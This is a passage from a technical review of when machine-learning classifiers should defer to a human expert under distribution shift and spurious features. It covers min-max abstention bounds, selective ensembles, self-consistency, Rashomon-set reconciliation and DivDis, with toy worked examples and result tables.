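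The developer doesn't know the true rule, but it must be in the version space V. Min-max abstention therefore chooses the deferral probabilities that make the worst case as small as possible:

minimise, over all a, the maximum of L(g, a) over all g in V.

Kalai and Kanade stress that this problem has no unknowns. The training examples determine V, and the developer already has the model and the new inputs, so a computer can solve it without any information about the true rule or the two distributions.

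The program alternates between looking for the rule in V with the highest loss under the current deferral probabilities and adjusting those probabilities. For the search, it uses the same artificial dataset as Rejectron, except that the number of copies of each new input is proportional to 1 − aᵢ, so inputs on which the system is already likely to defer count for little. Raising aᵢ lowers that rule's loss in proportion to 1 − α where the rule disagrees with h, and raises it in proportion to α where they agree. Because the worst-case loss is a convex function of the probabilities, standard methods come within 1/n of the minimum in a number of steps polynomial in n.

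In the toy problem with α = 0.2, the program starts with no deferrals. If the model is the background rule, the worst rule is the shape rule, with a loss of 0.10. The program raises the deferral probability to 1 on the ten conflict inputs and leaves it at 0 on the other 90, so the loss becomes 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, whichever of the four rules is true. The result is the same for any other perfect model, because one of the four rules disagrees with it on every conflict input, as the "either" rule does with the "both" rule.

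In the factory, the loss under the worst rule is 0.01 if the system defers on nothing, and deferring on all 100 items gives a loss of 0.2, so the program lets the model answer. If an adversary submits one item 30 times, the worst-case loss from answering rises to 0.30, and deferring on the copies reduces it to 0.07.

### The bound and what its symbols mean

Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss of min-max abstention is at most

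α × |P − Q| + 2d × lg(3n) / n.

- α is the cost of one deferral, where an error costs 1.
- P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the new inputs.
- |P − Q| is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible inputs, of the difference between their probabilities under P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no inputs in common.
- d is the VC dimension of the class.
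- n is the number of labelled training examples, and also the number of unlabelled new inputs.
- lg is the logarithm to base 2.

The proof compares the system with an imaginary developer who knows which new inputs come from the shifted part of Q. This developer defers on those inputs, for a loss of α times their share, and lets the model answer the rest. The remaining inputs look like the training data, so by standard learning theory all the perfect rules nearly agree on them. Min-max abstention has the smallest worst-case loss of any choice of deferrals, so its worst-case loss is no higher than the developer's. The true rule is in V, so the actual loss of min-max abstention is no higher than its worst-case loss.

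In the toy example, P gives probability 0.5 to each kind of matching picture. If Q contains 10 per cent conflict inputs, split evenly between the two kinds, it gives 0.45 to each kind of matching picture and 0.05 to each kind of conflict input. The distance is ½ × 4 × 0.05 = 0.10, and with α = 0.2 the deferral term is 0.02.

| n | Deferral term | Sampling term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
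| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.032 |

At n = 100 the bound is useless, because deferring on every picture would give a loss of only 0.2. At n = 1,000 it is still slightly worse than the loss of 0.10 that answering everything could give. At n = 10,000 it is about a third of that. The actual loss averages 0.02 at all three sizes, as long as the training set contains both kinds of matching picture. The bound is looser because it must hold for every class with d = 4 and every pair of distributions.

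Total variation can also exaggerate the problem. Suppose the new pictures contain no conflict inputs, but both bits are 1 in 80 per cent of them and 0 in the other 20 per cent. The distance from the training distribution is 0.3, so the deferral term is 0.06, although the system has no reason to defer on anything. In a second version of the theorem, the deferral term depends only on inputs that are more than k times as common in Q as in P, and the sampling term is multiplied by k. With k = 1.6 the deferral term disappears, and at n = 10,000 the bound is 0.019 instead of 0.072.

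A related theorem covers an adversary who knows the model and replaces some of the new inputs. The deferral term is then α times the share of replaced inputs, the same as if the developer knew which inputs had been replaced.

### A guarantee without the right rule

The computation gives no evidence about whether shape or background determines the label. All four rules are still in the version space afterwards, and the bound holds whichever is true. In this setting, a system that can't tell which of several explanations of its data is right can therefore still decide which cases to defer and have a bound on its loss, as long as the right explanation is among the candidates.

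The drawback of min-max abstention is that it guards against the worst rule even if that rule is unlikely. Suppose each deferral incurs a loss of 0.7 because the only available expert is expensive. The program still defers on the conflict inputs, at a loss of 0.07, because answering them would lose 0.10 under the worst rule. If the four rules were equally likely, answering would lose only 0.05 on average. A developer with good reason to assign probabilities to the rules might prefer to minimise the average loss.

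The theorem also holds when deferral is useless. In the date-stamp example, the system defers on every new picture. The two distributions have no inputs in common, so the deferral term in the bound is the full 0.2.

The deferrals may also fall mostly on one group. If a group is missing from the training data, its members' inputs are outside the training distribution, so the system may send most of these people to a slower process. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using their method in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning at all.

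### When the assumptions fail

If the true rule is not in the class, agreement among the remaining rules does not guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the toy developer allows only the six rules that need at most one question, but the true rule is "1 only if both bits are 1". The version space contains the shape and background rules, so a sequential learner asks about the first picture with shape 1 and background 0 and learns that the label is 0. Only the background rule is left. On a picture with shape 0 and background 1, the learner answers 1 without asking, which is wrong. Li and colleagues note that the limit on how many questions the learner asks can hold even when the true rule is outside the class, but the answers may then be wrong.

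If labels are noisy, the version space may be empty. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some rule in the class has an error of at most η on both the training and the new data, and that the developer knows η. They show that no algorithm can guarantee a rate of errors and deferrals below an amount proportional to √η. If η is one per cent, √η is ten per cent, so a little noise can make the guarantee much weaker. Kalai and Kanade allow noisy labels in their results on linear regression but leave the question open for classification.

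One way to handle noise is to replace the version space with a Rashomon set. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes and improves LESS, a method that defers wherever two rules in this set disagree. LESS makes the tolerance large enough that the set very probably contains the best rule in the class. If it does, every answer LESS gives matches that rule's answer. How often LESS defers depends partly on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly disagreement shrinks as rules get closer to the best one.

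In LESS, "best" means most accurate on the training distribution, so under structural conflict the system eventually agrees with the wrong rule. In one version of the toy problem, four per cent of the training pictures are conflict inputs labelled by background. For 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.36, so all four rules stay in the set and the system defers on conflict inputs. The tolerance shrinks as the data grow, and after more than five million examples it falls below 0.02, the training error of "both" and "either". Only the background rule then remains, so the system answers every conflict input wrongly. The improved method, ILESS, uses a tighter formula and reaches this point after about 38,000 examples.

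Min-max abstention fails on the same data with far fewer examples, because its version space has no tolerance and contains only the background rule. The program therefore computes a possible loss of zero and never defers. If ten per cent of the new pictures are conflict inputs, the distance between the distributions is 0.06, and at n = 10,000 the bound is 0.012 + 0.012 = 0.024. Judged by shape, the actual loss is 0.10, about four times the bound, and the developer cannot tell this from the calculation.

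The theorem requires the same labelling rule in training and in use, and only the inputs may change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, which meets this condition until the law changes. A structural conflict often violates the condition too. A skin lesion without ink was usually harmless in the training photographs, but in a clinic where nobody draws ink, an identical photograph may show a cancer. The correct label for the same image has changed, and agreement among models trained on the old labels cannot reveal this.

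The algorithm also requires a set of unlabelled new inputs, about as many as the training examples. This suits work that arrives in batches, or an image filter whose operators review each day's decisions in the evening. For a single new input, Kalai and Kanade swap it for one input in an existing unlabelled sample, rerun the algorithm and use the deferral probability it assigns to the new input. If the sample is out of date, the guarantee no longer applies.

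Finally, both algorithms need a search that always finds the worst rule, so they assume a procedure that returns the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. Kalai and Kanade point out that this is NP-hard for many simple classes, so no fast method is known that always succeeds. A developer can train a neural network instead, but loses the guarantee. In the toy problem with 100 training pictures, Rejectron's artificial dataset has 10,200 examples. The background rule gets 100 of them wrong and the shape rule 90, a difference of about 0.1 per cent. Simplicity bias, which lowered the accuracy of Shah and colleagues' networks by five points, could easily make the search miss a rival rule here. When the search fails, the program always detects less disagreement than exists and defers too little, which is the dangerous kind of error.

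### An imitator that asks its mentor

A system that acts in the world faces a further difficulty because its actions affect which inputs it sees next, so a single mistake can lead to situations that would never have arisen otherwise. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2021) studies a system that learns to act as a human mentor would, can ask the mentor at any step, and never gets to start again.

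The imitator begins with many possible models of the mentor and a prior probability for each. Each time it sees the mentor act, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it considers only the most probable models. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the mentor to act.

Suppose the leading models in the toy problem are the shape and background rules, and each gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99. On a matching picture they assign the same probabilities, so the lowest probabilities for the two labels add up to 1 and the imitator never asks. On a conflict input, the lowest probability for each label is 0.01, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.98. If both models give each label 0.5 because the picture is blurred, the lowest probabilities again add up to 1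 and the imitator doesn't ask. It therefore asks when evidence is missing, but not because of noise that all the leading models predict.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks the mentor less and less often. They also prove an upper limit on how likely an event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the mentor acting the whole time. As in the other theorems, the true model must be among the candidates, and the prior must give it enough weight to stay among the leading ones. Unlike the version-space methods, the approach allows for a mentor whose actions are partly random.

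Structural conflict means something different here because the imitator is judged against the mentor's behaviour. If the background and shape rules start out equally probable and the mentor labels four conflict inputs by background, the background rule becomes 99⁴, or about 96 million, times as probable as the shape rule. The imitator then stops asking and labels by background, as the mentor did. If the mentor was only in a hurry and would have judged later pictures by shape, the guarantee helps only if the candidates include a model of a mentor who is sometimes in a hurry.

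### Accepting or refusing a whole batch

More recently, in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan tried to avoid the hard search for the worst rule by testing the whole batch of new inputs instead of deferring on single ones. The learner compares the unlabelled new inputs with the training inputs. If the test passes, the learner's classifier must have low error on the new distribution, and if the two input distributions are the same, the test must pass with high probability. They give efficient algorithms for some classes, such as linear classifiers when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

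Accepting or rejecting whole batches reduces coverage. In the toy problem with 10 per cent conflict inputs, for any classifier, at least one of the four perfect rules disagrees with it on every conflict input, so its error could be 10 per cent. A learner that guarantees an error below 10 per cent therefore has to reject the whole batch, including the 90 per cent of pictures on which the four rules agree. Min-max abstention would answer those pictures and defer only on the rest.

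## Deferral triggered by disagreement in experiments

The algorithms with guarantees need a search that always finds the worst rival rule, which nobody can promise for a large neural network. An approach that takes less computation is to train the same kind of model many times, have the trained models vote on each input, and abstain when the vote is too close.

### Selective ensembles

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, wanted to stop a person's prediction from depending on the random seed. Their target is the mode prediction, the label that a training procedure would give an input most often if a developer could repeat it endlessly. A selective ensemble estimates it as follows:

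1. Train n models that differ only in their random seed, or in which single training example the developer leaves out.
2. For a new input, count the votes for the most popular label and for the runner-up.
3. Calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of those votes were the toss of a fair coin (a two-sided binomial test).
4. Answer with the leading label if this probability is at most α, and abstain otherwise.

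With α = 0.05, an ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes for one label to give an answer, and an ensemble of 20 needs at least 15. An ensemble of five can never answer, because if each model voted by coin toss, the probability of a unanimous vote would be 2/2⁵, or 6.25 per cent, which is above α. In the experiments, ensembles of five always abstained.

On any input, the probability that the ensemble answers with a label other than the mode prediction is at most α. If it abstains on at most a fraction β of inputs on average, it fails to return the mode prediction on at most α + β of inputs on average. Two independently trained ensembles therefore give different outputs on at most 2(α + β) of inputs on average, counting an abstention as different from an answer.

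Black and colleagues tested this on seven datasets. For each tabular dataset, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and drew 24 single networks and 24 ensembles of each size from them. For the image datasets, they trained 200 networks and drew ten ensembles of each size. An input is unstable if at least two of the drawn models label it differently. The table gives percentages, with errors among answered inputs calculated from the published accuracies and abstention rates.

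| Dataset | Unstable inputs, single networks | Abstentions, 10 models | Abstentions, 20 models | Error among answered inputs, 20 models | Error of an ordinary vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0 | 29.1 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 25.3 |
| Income (Adult) | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Seizures | 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
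| Clothing images | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Tissue images | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

Selective ensembles of ten or more models left no unstable inputs in any dataset. "Unstable" here must mean that ensembles gave contradictory answers, since two ensembles with different members are unlikely to abstain on exactly the same people. The bound is much looser. For German credit with 20 models, it is 2 × (0.05 + 0.165), or 43 per cent.

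Abstention hardly changed the errors. The warfarin ensembles never contradicted one another, but they were still wrong on 31 per cent of the patients for whom they recommended a dose. On German credit, where abstention helped most, the ensemble deferred 16.5 per cent of the applicants and avoided errors on about half of them, as one would expect if the runs are close to chance on those applicants. Most runs share the remaining errors.

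The vote also doesn't account for the reasons behind the predictions. Black and colleagues prove that, for any yes-or-no classifier, another exists that predicts the same labels but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Among their German credit models, pairs of networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most influential features.

### Self-consistency

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a stricter rule. They draw 101 random samples, with replacement, from the training data and train one model on each. If B₀ of the B models predict 0 for a person and B₁ predict 1, the self-consistency of that prediction is

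SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)),

which is the share of pairs of models that agree. It is 1 for a unanimous vote and about 0.5 for an even split. The system answers with the majority label if SC is at least a threshold κ, which they set to 0.75, and abstains otherwise. With 101 models, the system tolerates at most 14 dissenters.

The binomial test has no such fixed limit on dissent. It identifies the more common label, and with more models it can do so for closer votes. With 101 models, a selective ensemble answers on a split of 61 to 40, even though self-consistency is only 0.52. Cooper and colleagues therefore object that the method of Black and colleagues does not remove the arbitrariness they care about. If 40 per cent of equally good models would have decided against someone, a larger ensemble settles which side has the majority but does not reduce that share.

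The experiments cover recidivism (COMPAS), German and Taiwanese credit, two collections of income and employment data, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas, with up to 576,978 examples. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in COMPAS would fall below the agreement threshold. On Old Adult, the older of the two income datasets, single forests were wrong on 17 per cent of people. The abstaining system was wrong on 8 per cent of those it answered, and the error rate on the people it deferred was close to 40 per cent. If the 17 per cent is roughly a weighted average of these two rates, the system deferred a little over a quarter of the people.

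Cooper and colleagues also tried to abstain less with a method they call super ensembling, in which each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of many models. On Old Adult, this reduced abstention, but the error among people who received a prediction rose from 8 to 14 per cent.

The toy problem shows that voting twice is dangerous because the inner vote can hide the minority. Suppose that training returns the background rule in 60 per cent of runs and the shape rule in 40 per cent. On a conflict input, SC is about 0.52 and the simple system defers. A majority vote of 101 such models follows the background rule about 98 per cent of the time, so SC across these votes is about 0.96 and the super ensemble answers, even though there is no new evidence about backgrounds.

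### Stability and conflict inputs

Both systems make predictions repeatable, which matters to anyone who would otherwise get a different decision after a routine retraining. Dealing with spurious features, however, requires reducing errors on conflict inputs. The table shows how these two goals differ in the toy problem, where 20 of 100 new pictures are conflict inputs and the pools differ only in how often training returns each rule.

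| What training returns | Typical vote of 20 models on a conflict input | SC | Pictures answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four perfect rules equally often | 10 to 10 | 0.50 | 80 | 0 |
| Shape in 90% of runs, background in 10% | 18 to 2 | 0.82 | 100 | 0 |
| Background in 90% of runs, shape in 10% | 18 to 2 | 0.82 | 100 | 20 |
| Background in every run | 20 to 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 20 |

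The middle two pools have the same votes, self-consistency and coverage, but one is always right and the other is wrong on every conflict input. Both abstention rules let both pools answer. In the first row, a selective ensemble would occasionally answer by chance, because 20 fair coin flips split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about four per cent of the time.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that a training procedure may settle on a stable solution that misclassifies certain inputs, and Cooper and colleagues note that a system can be perfectly self-consistent but inaccurate. Both groups tested on held-out data from the same datasets they used for training, so conflict inputs were as rare in testing as in training. The resampling that Cooper and colleagues use does not add any conflict inputs.

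A developer could replace the retrained copies with models trained to differ, such as a D-BAT pair. The binomial test would then no longer be valid, because it assumes that the voters are independent draws from one training procedure, and a D-BAT model depends on the ones trained before it. Vote counts in such a pool reflect the developer's choices. The natural rule is to defer on any disagreement, though this lowers coverage when the model class is flexible.

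### Language models with an expert on call

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, start from the problem that near-optimal models may agree and be jointly wrong. They score an input x by

c(x) = |average score − ½| − average change in the models' scores when x moves slightly.

The first term is large when the models together strongly favor one label. The second lowers the result if small random changes to the input change the predictions, which suggests that the input is near a decision boundary. The system sends the input to an expert if c(x) is below a threshold.

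The experiments used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge film reviews and detect paraphrases, and a larger model, T0, fine-tuned to classify bank customers and incomes from tables rewritten as text. In each case, 100 models were kept, trained with different seeds, whose error was within three percentage points of the best. For each pool size from one to 30 models, 500 pools were drawn and compared with the full 100. A separate rule, rather than the language models, determines when to defer.

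For BERT on paraphrases, the full pool was wrong on about 17 per cent of the sentence pairs. At the chosen threshold, the system could defer up to 15 percentage points more than the pool's error rate, or about a third of the pairs. A single model let about 40 per cent of its errors through without review, a pool of three about 25 per cent and the full pool about 15 per cent. Most of the improvement beyond three models came by ten, and the larger pools sent somewhat more correct answers to the expert.

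The result is encouraging for ordinary test data, and it shows that models trained from several seeds can catch errors that one model's confidence and stability do not reveal. It does not cover the joint errors that Banerjee and colleagues begin with, because they did not test shifted data. In the toy pool where 90 per cent of runs follow the background, the average score on a conflict input is 0.1 or 0.9. The first term is then 0.4, well above the threshold of 0.25 at which nearly all errors in the paraphrase experiment reached the expert. The system therefore answers unless small changes to the picture affect the rules.

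### Confidence as the rival trigger

The simplest trigger needs only one model, which abstains when its confidence, the highest class probability, is low. To compare two triggers, a developer should fix the coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and compare the selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that if confidence is calibrated, no other score gives a lower selective risk at any coverage. Confidence is calibrated when the model is right on 90 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.9, and likewise for other values.

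A model that is calibrated on ordinary test data can be miscalibrated after a shift. Suppose the background rule gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 on every picture. It is right on 80 of the 100 new toy pictures, but because its confidence never varies, any threshold makes it answer all of them or none. Heng and Soh consider shifts of this kind, where the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same, too little studied. They propose scores that compare an input's distance to training examples the model classified correctly with its distance to those it got wrong. These scores are undefined for the four toy rules, which all get every training example right.

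Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that abstain when their confidence is low on five datasets with known spurious features. They split each dataset by label and spurious feature, so that some groups consist of conflict inputs, such as water birds photographed on land. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group rose much less and sometimes fell.

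- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.
- On birds, chest X-rays and toxic online comments, it rose in some ranges of coverage and fell in others.
- On the sentence pairs of MNLI, where the spurious feature was the presence of negation words, it rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered only half of all inputs. In the next-worst group it rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

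The worst groups contained disproportionately many inputs on which the model was confident and wrong, and abstaining can lower accuracy in such groups. A prediction's margin is its confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Suppose the margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 1 in an easy group and −1 in a hard group. Without abstention, accuracy is 84 per cent in the easy group and 16 per cent in the hard one. If the model abstains when its confidence is below 1, it answers 52 per cent of the inputs in each group, with accuracies of 96 and 4 per cent. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margin distributions that meet a condition on their shape, as the normal distribution does, abstaining raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50 per cent and lowers it in a group that starts below.

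They obtained similar results with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much one network's predictions vary from one random dropout to the next. This form of disagreement takes little compute, but it did no better than confidence. The experiment did not test separately trained networks, but Shah and colleagues' networks ignored all the complex features, so there is little reason to expect retraining alone to do much better. Similarly, in Madras and colleagues' experiments on celebrity photographs, the search for flat directions barely outperformed low confidence even where it worked best.

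Another design compares explanations directly. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) classifies simulated videos of pairs of vesicles, cell-sized lipid bubbles that may be joined by a thin neck or fully separate. The neck is often invisible in a flat image. The model has one component for each possibility, which predicts the next frame of the video, and the system abstains when both predict about equally well. At 80 per cent coverage, its selective risk was practically the same as that of a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks (3.80 per cent against 3.82). But the share of abstentions that fell on videos the simulator had marked as ambiguous was four percentage points higher for *CHASE*. Training both kinds of system on the ambiguity labels as well increased this difference to 28 points, again with nearly the same risk.

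Jhawar and colleagues found gains in the same direction when they tested on a simulated physical regime left out of training. They also tested the system on 11 real pairs, and it answered eight, all correctly. It abstained on the only separate pair, which a classifier without the option to abstain called joined. Comparing explanations therefore improved the choice of cases on which the system abstained, but did not lower its error rate. Here the video is ambiguous because the neck is hidden, and the training data cover both explanations. In the toy problem, the picture is clear but the training set lacks the needed evidence, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would carry over.

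### Making the good models agree

Disagreement can also be treated as a defect and removed. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) edit the predictions of near-optimal models until they agree, so that a person denied a loan cannot point to an equally good model that would have approved it. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, uses labelled validation examples held out from training.

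1. Find the pair of models whose scores differ most on the validation examples.
2. Collect the examples on which one model's score exceeds the other's by more than a set amount, and do the same in the opposite direction. Keep the larger collection.
3. Use the labels to find which of the two models does worse on that collection.
4. Shift the worse model's scores there by z = λ(average label − its average score) + (1 − λ)(average score of all models − its average score), where λ sets how much the labels count. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's squared error by a minimum amount.
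5. Apply the same shift to new inputs on which the same pair differs in the same direction, and repeat with other pairs.

They applied it to 25 models of five types on each of four datasets and counted how often two models' scores differed by more than 0.05. The changes below are relative to the plain average of the 25 models.

| Dataset | Change in disagreement rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
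| Income (Adult) | −99.7% | +0.3% |
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.7% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% |

Reconciled models are more accurate than a model picked at random, which on COMPAS is 3.3 per cent less accurate than the average. But reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement on COMPAS without removing the errors of the average. A system that deferred when models disagreed would then answer most of the cases it had previously deferred. Haghighat and colleagues say that reducing disagreement need not correct a bias that the models share.

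Whether reconciliation corrects an error depends on the labels of the disputed inputs. Suppose the toy developer has a shape model and a background model, and the validation set includes two pictures with shape 1 and background 0. If a careful labeller gave them the label 1, the background model does worse on them. With λ = ½, its score on such pictures rises from 0 to 0.75. Both models then correctly answer 1 on all new pictures of this kind, and the developer no longer needs to defer on them. If a hurried labeller instead labelled them 0 based on the background, the shape model's score falls from 1 to 0.25. Both models then wrongly answer 0 on every such picture, and there is no longer a disagreement to alert the developer to the error.

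If the validation set has no conflict inputs, the two models never differ on it, so the method changes nothing and they still disagree on new conflict inputs. In real data, however, models differ for many reasons at once. Suppose the shape model also scores blurred pictures too high. The validation labels show this, and the method lowers the shape model's score on every new picture where it exceeds the background model's. That includes sharp pictures with shape 1 and background 0, even though the validation set contained no information about them.

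Another of their methods, outlier correction, flips a training label when the average prediction of the good models strongly contradicts it. This is sensible if the label was mistyped. But suppose two of the training pictures are correctly labelled conflict inputs, and simplicity bias has led all 25 models to learn the background rule. The average contradicts both labels, so the method flips them and deletes the only evidence in the training set that the models are wrong. Someone who knows the task would have to check the flagged examples before the method changes their labels.

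### The costs of deferring

The most visible drawback of deferral is lost coverage. If a system defers a share a of its cases and errs on a share e of the rest, and the person who takes over errs on a share h of the deferred cases, the total error is (1 − a)e + ah. On Old Adult, a is roughly 28 per cent and e is 8 per cent. If the person errs on 20 per cent of the deferred cases, the total error is about 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a single forest. At 40 per cent the benefit disappears, and the organisation has paid for both the system and a person to handle more than a quarter of the cases.

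An error rate of 40 per cent is plausible for these cases, because a clerk who reads the same file may do no better than the models where the outcome is close to chance. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. If the expert misjudged one in ten of the sentence pairs deferred at the upper limit, this would add about three percentage points to the error rate, which the system had reduced to about two or three per cent. A reviewer who sees which answer the models favour may also simply adopt it.

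Deferral can also affect some groups more than others. On the Old Adult dataset, Cooper and colleagues' simple system abstained more often for men than for women, though they rarely saw large differences in other datasets. They argue that uneven abstention may be reasonable, because the alternative is to predict more arbitrarily for one group. However, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) warn in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* that sending an underrepresented group to manual review more often can bring human prejudice back into the decision.

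The findings of Jones and colleagues suggest the opposite harm, that the people who most need a second opinion may never get one. Their chest X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, and models come to rely on the tube. Patients with fluid but no tube may still be undiagnosed, and the model is often confidently wrong about them. Cooper and colleagues found small gaps and Jones and colleagues large ones, perhaps partly because they chose different kinds of data. Cooper and colleagues compared error rates between demographic groups on common fairness benchmarks, while Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on a spurious feature.

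Broden and colleagues found related failures in 900 versions of a system that they trained on German employment records to predict long-term unemployment. Each version gives a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a stated rate, so a set with several outcomes could alert a caseworker to an uncertain prediction. For some minority groups, the sets contained the true outcome less often than the stated rate, and the size of the shortfall depended on design decisions that a developer might consider routine.

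## Using a deferred case to learn which model is right

A deferred case takes up someone's time, but their answer can show that some of the near-optimal models are wrong. More data like the training data cannot do this, because those models already agree on it. In active learning, a system chooses which inputs a person should label.

### Two labels in the toy problem

Suppose the developer of the toy system has kept all four perfect rules, and the system defers on the first picture with shape 1 and background 0. A person who knows the task labels it 1. This removes the "background" and "both" rules and leaves "shape" and "either", which differ only on pictures with shape 0 and background 1. The system defers again on the first such picture, the person labels it 0, and only the "shape" rule is left. Any other pair of answers would also have left exactly one rule.

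| Label for shape 1, background 0 | Label for shape 0, background 1 | Rule left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shape |
| 0 | 1 | Background |
| 0 | 0 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | Either |

If 20 of every 100 new pictures are conflict inputs, ten of each kind, coverage rises from 80 to 90 per cent after the first answer and to 100 per cent after the second. Over 10,000 pictures, the system defers twice, whereas one that ignored the answers would defer 2,000 times.

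A tolerance above zero makes each answer count for less. At ε = 0.05, one answer leaves the background rule with one error in 101 pictures, so it stays in the Rashomon set. The developer needs six such answers to remove it, or 527 if the training set has 10,000 pictures. Judging the rival models only on the deferred cases avoids this dilution.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, first train models that disagree and then use a few labels to choose between them. Like D-BAT, which trains each new model to contradict the earlier ones, their method DivDis needs unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will work. It trains a single network with several output layers, called heads, on top of shared internal features. Each head acts as a separate model. Training minimises

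Σᵢ (training loss of head i) + λ₁ × Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ × Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p),

where the middle sum runs over all pairs of heads and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled inputs. It is zero if one head's answer gives no clue to the other's. The last term compares pᵢ, the shares of each label among head i's answers, with the shares p that the developer expects. It stops a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label.

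Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over plain disagreement because a model that always gives the opposite of another's answer relies on the same features. If the four kinds of toy picture are equally common among the unlabelled ones, the background rule has 1 bit of mutual information both with a copy of itself and with a rule that reverses its answer on every new picture. It has 0.31 bits with "both" or "either", and 0 with the shape rule. But if every unlabelled picture is a conflict input, the shape rule always gives the opposite answer to the background rule, so their mutual information is also 1 bit. That would explain why Benoit and colleagues got the best results from DivDis when the two features matched in half of the unlabelled pictures, and from D-BAT when they never matched.

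For each unlabelled input, DivDis adds up the differences between the predictions of each pair of heads. A person labels the m inputs with the highest totals, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. With two heads, one for shape and one for background, one label is enough. With all four toy rules as heads, every conflict input has the same total, so the m inputs might all have shape 1 and background 0. "Shape" and "either" would then tie. DivDis chooses all m inputs before any are labelled, so unlike the system above, it cannot use the first answer to choose the next input.

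One of the two alternatives Lee and colleagues describe is for a person to label a random sample, which is possible in advance but less efficient. If 20 per cent of the pictures are conflict inputs, it takes 14 random pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one conflict input. They prove that 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. For the shape and background rules, with Δ = 0.2, that is 220 labels at 95 per cent confidence. This is many more than 14 because the bound must also hold for heads that make scattered mistakes.

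The other option needs no new labels. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect a head's output. Two heads gave the same answer to a training image of a digit stacked on a vehicle, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle matters can choose the right head from that one image.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on standard benchmarks after removing all conflict inputs from the training data. They used two heads and 16 labels. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, on the group of test inputs it handled worst. The third column shows the better of JTT, which gives extra weight to examples an ordinary model gets wrong, and Group DRO, which gives extra weight to groups the model handles badly.

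| Label, and the feature that always matched it in training | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird, background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Relation between two sentences, negation words | 22.8 | 40.5 | 71.5 |

The comparison favours DivDis, since reweighting cannot help when the training data contain no conflict inputs. A fairer test also gave rival methods labelled examples from the target data. On the bird and celebrity tasks, DivDis with four labels did better than two such methods with 128. On the digits and vehicles tasks, one well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head, which scored over 75 per cent, while the other methods scored at chance. But on the hair task, DivDis did worse than ordinary training.

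The gain was also small on real chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the misleading feature was the drain that doctors use to treat it. Among patients without a drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had chosen the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which a developer can do only after noticing the drains.

### Distinct patterns instead of duplicate models

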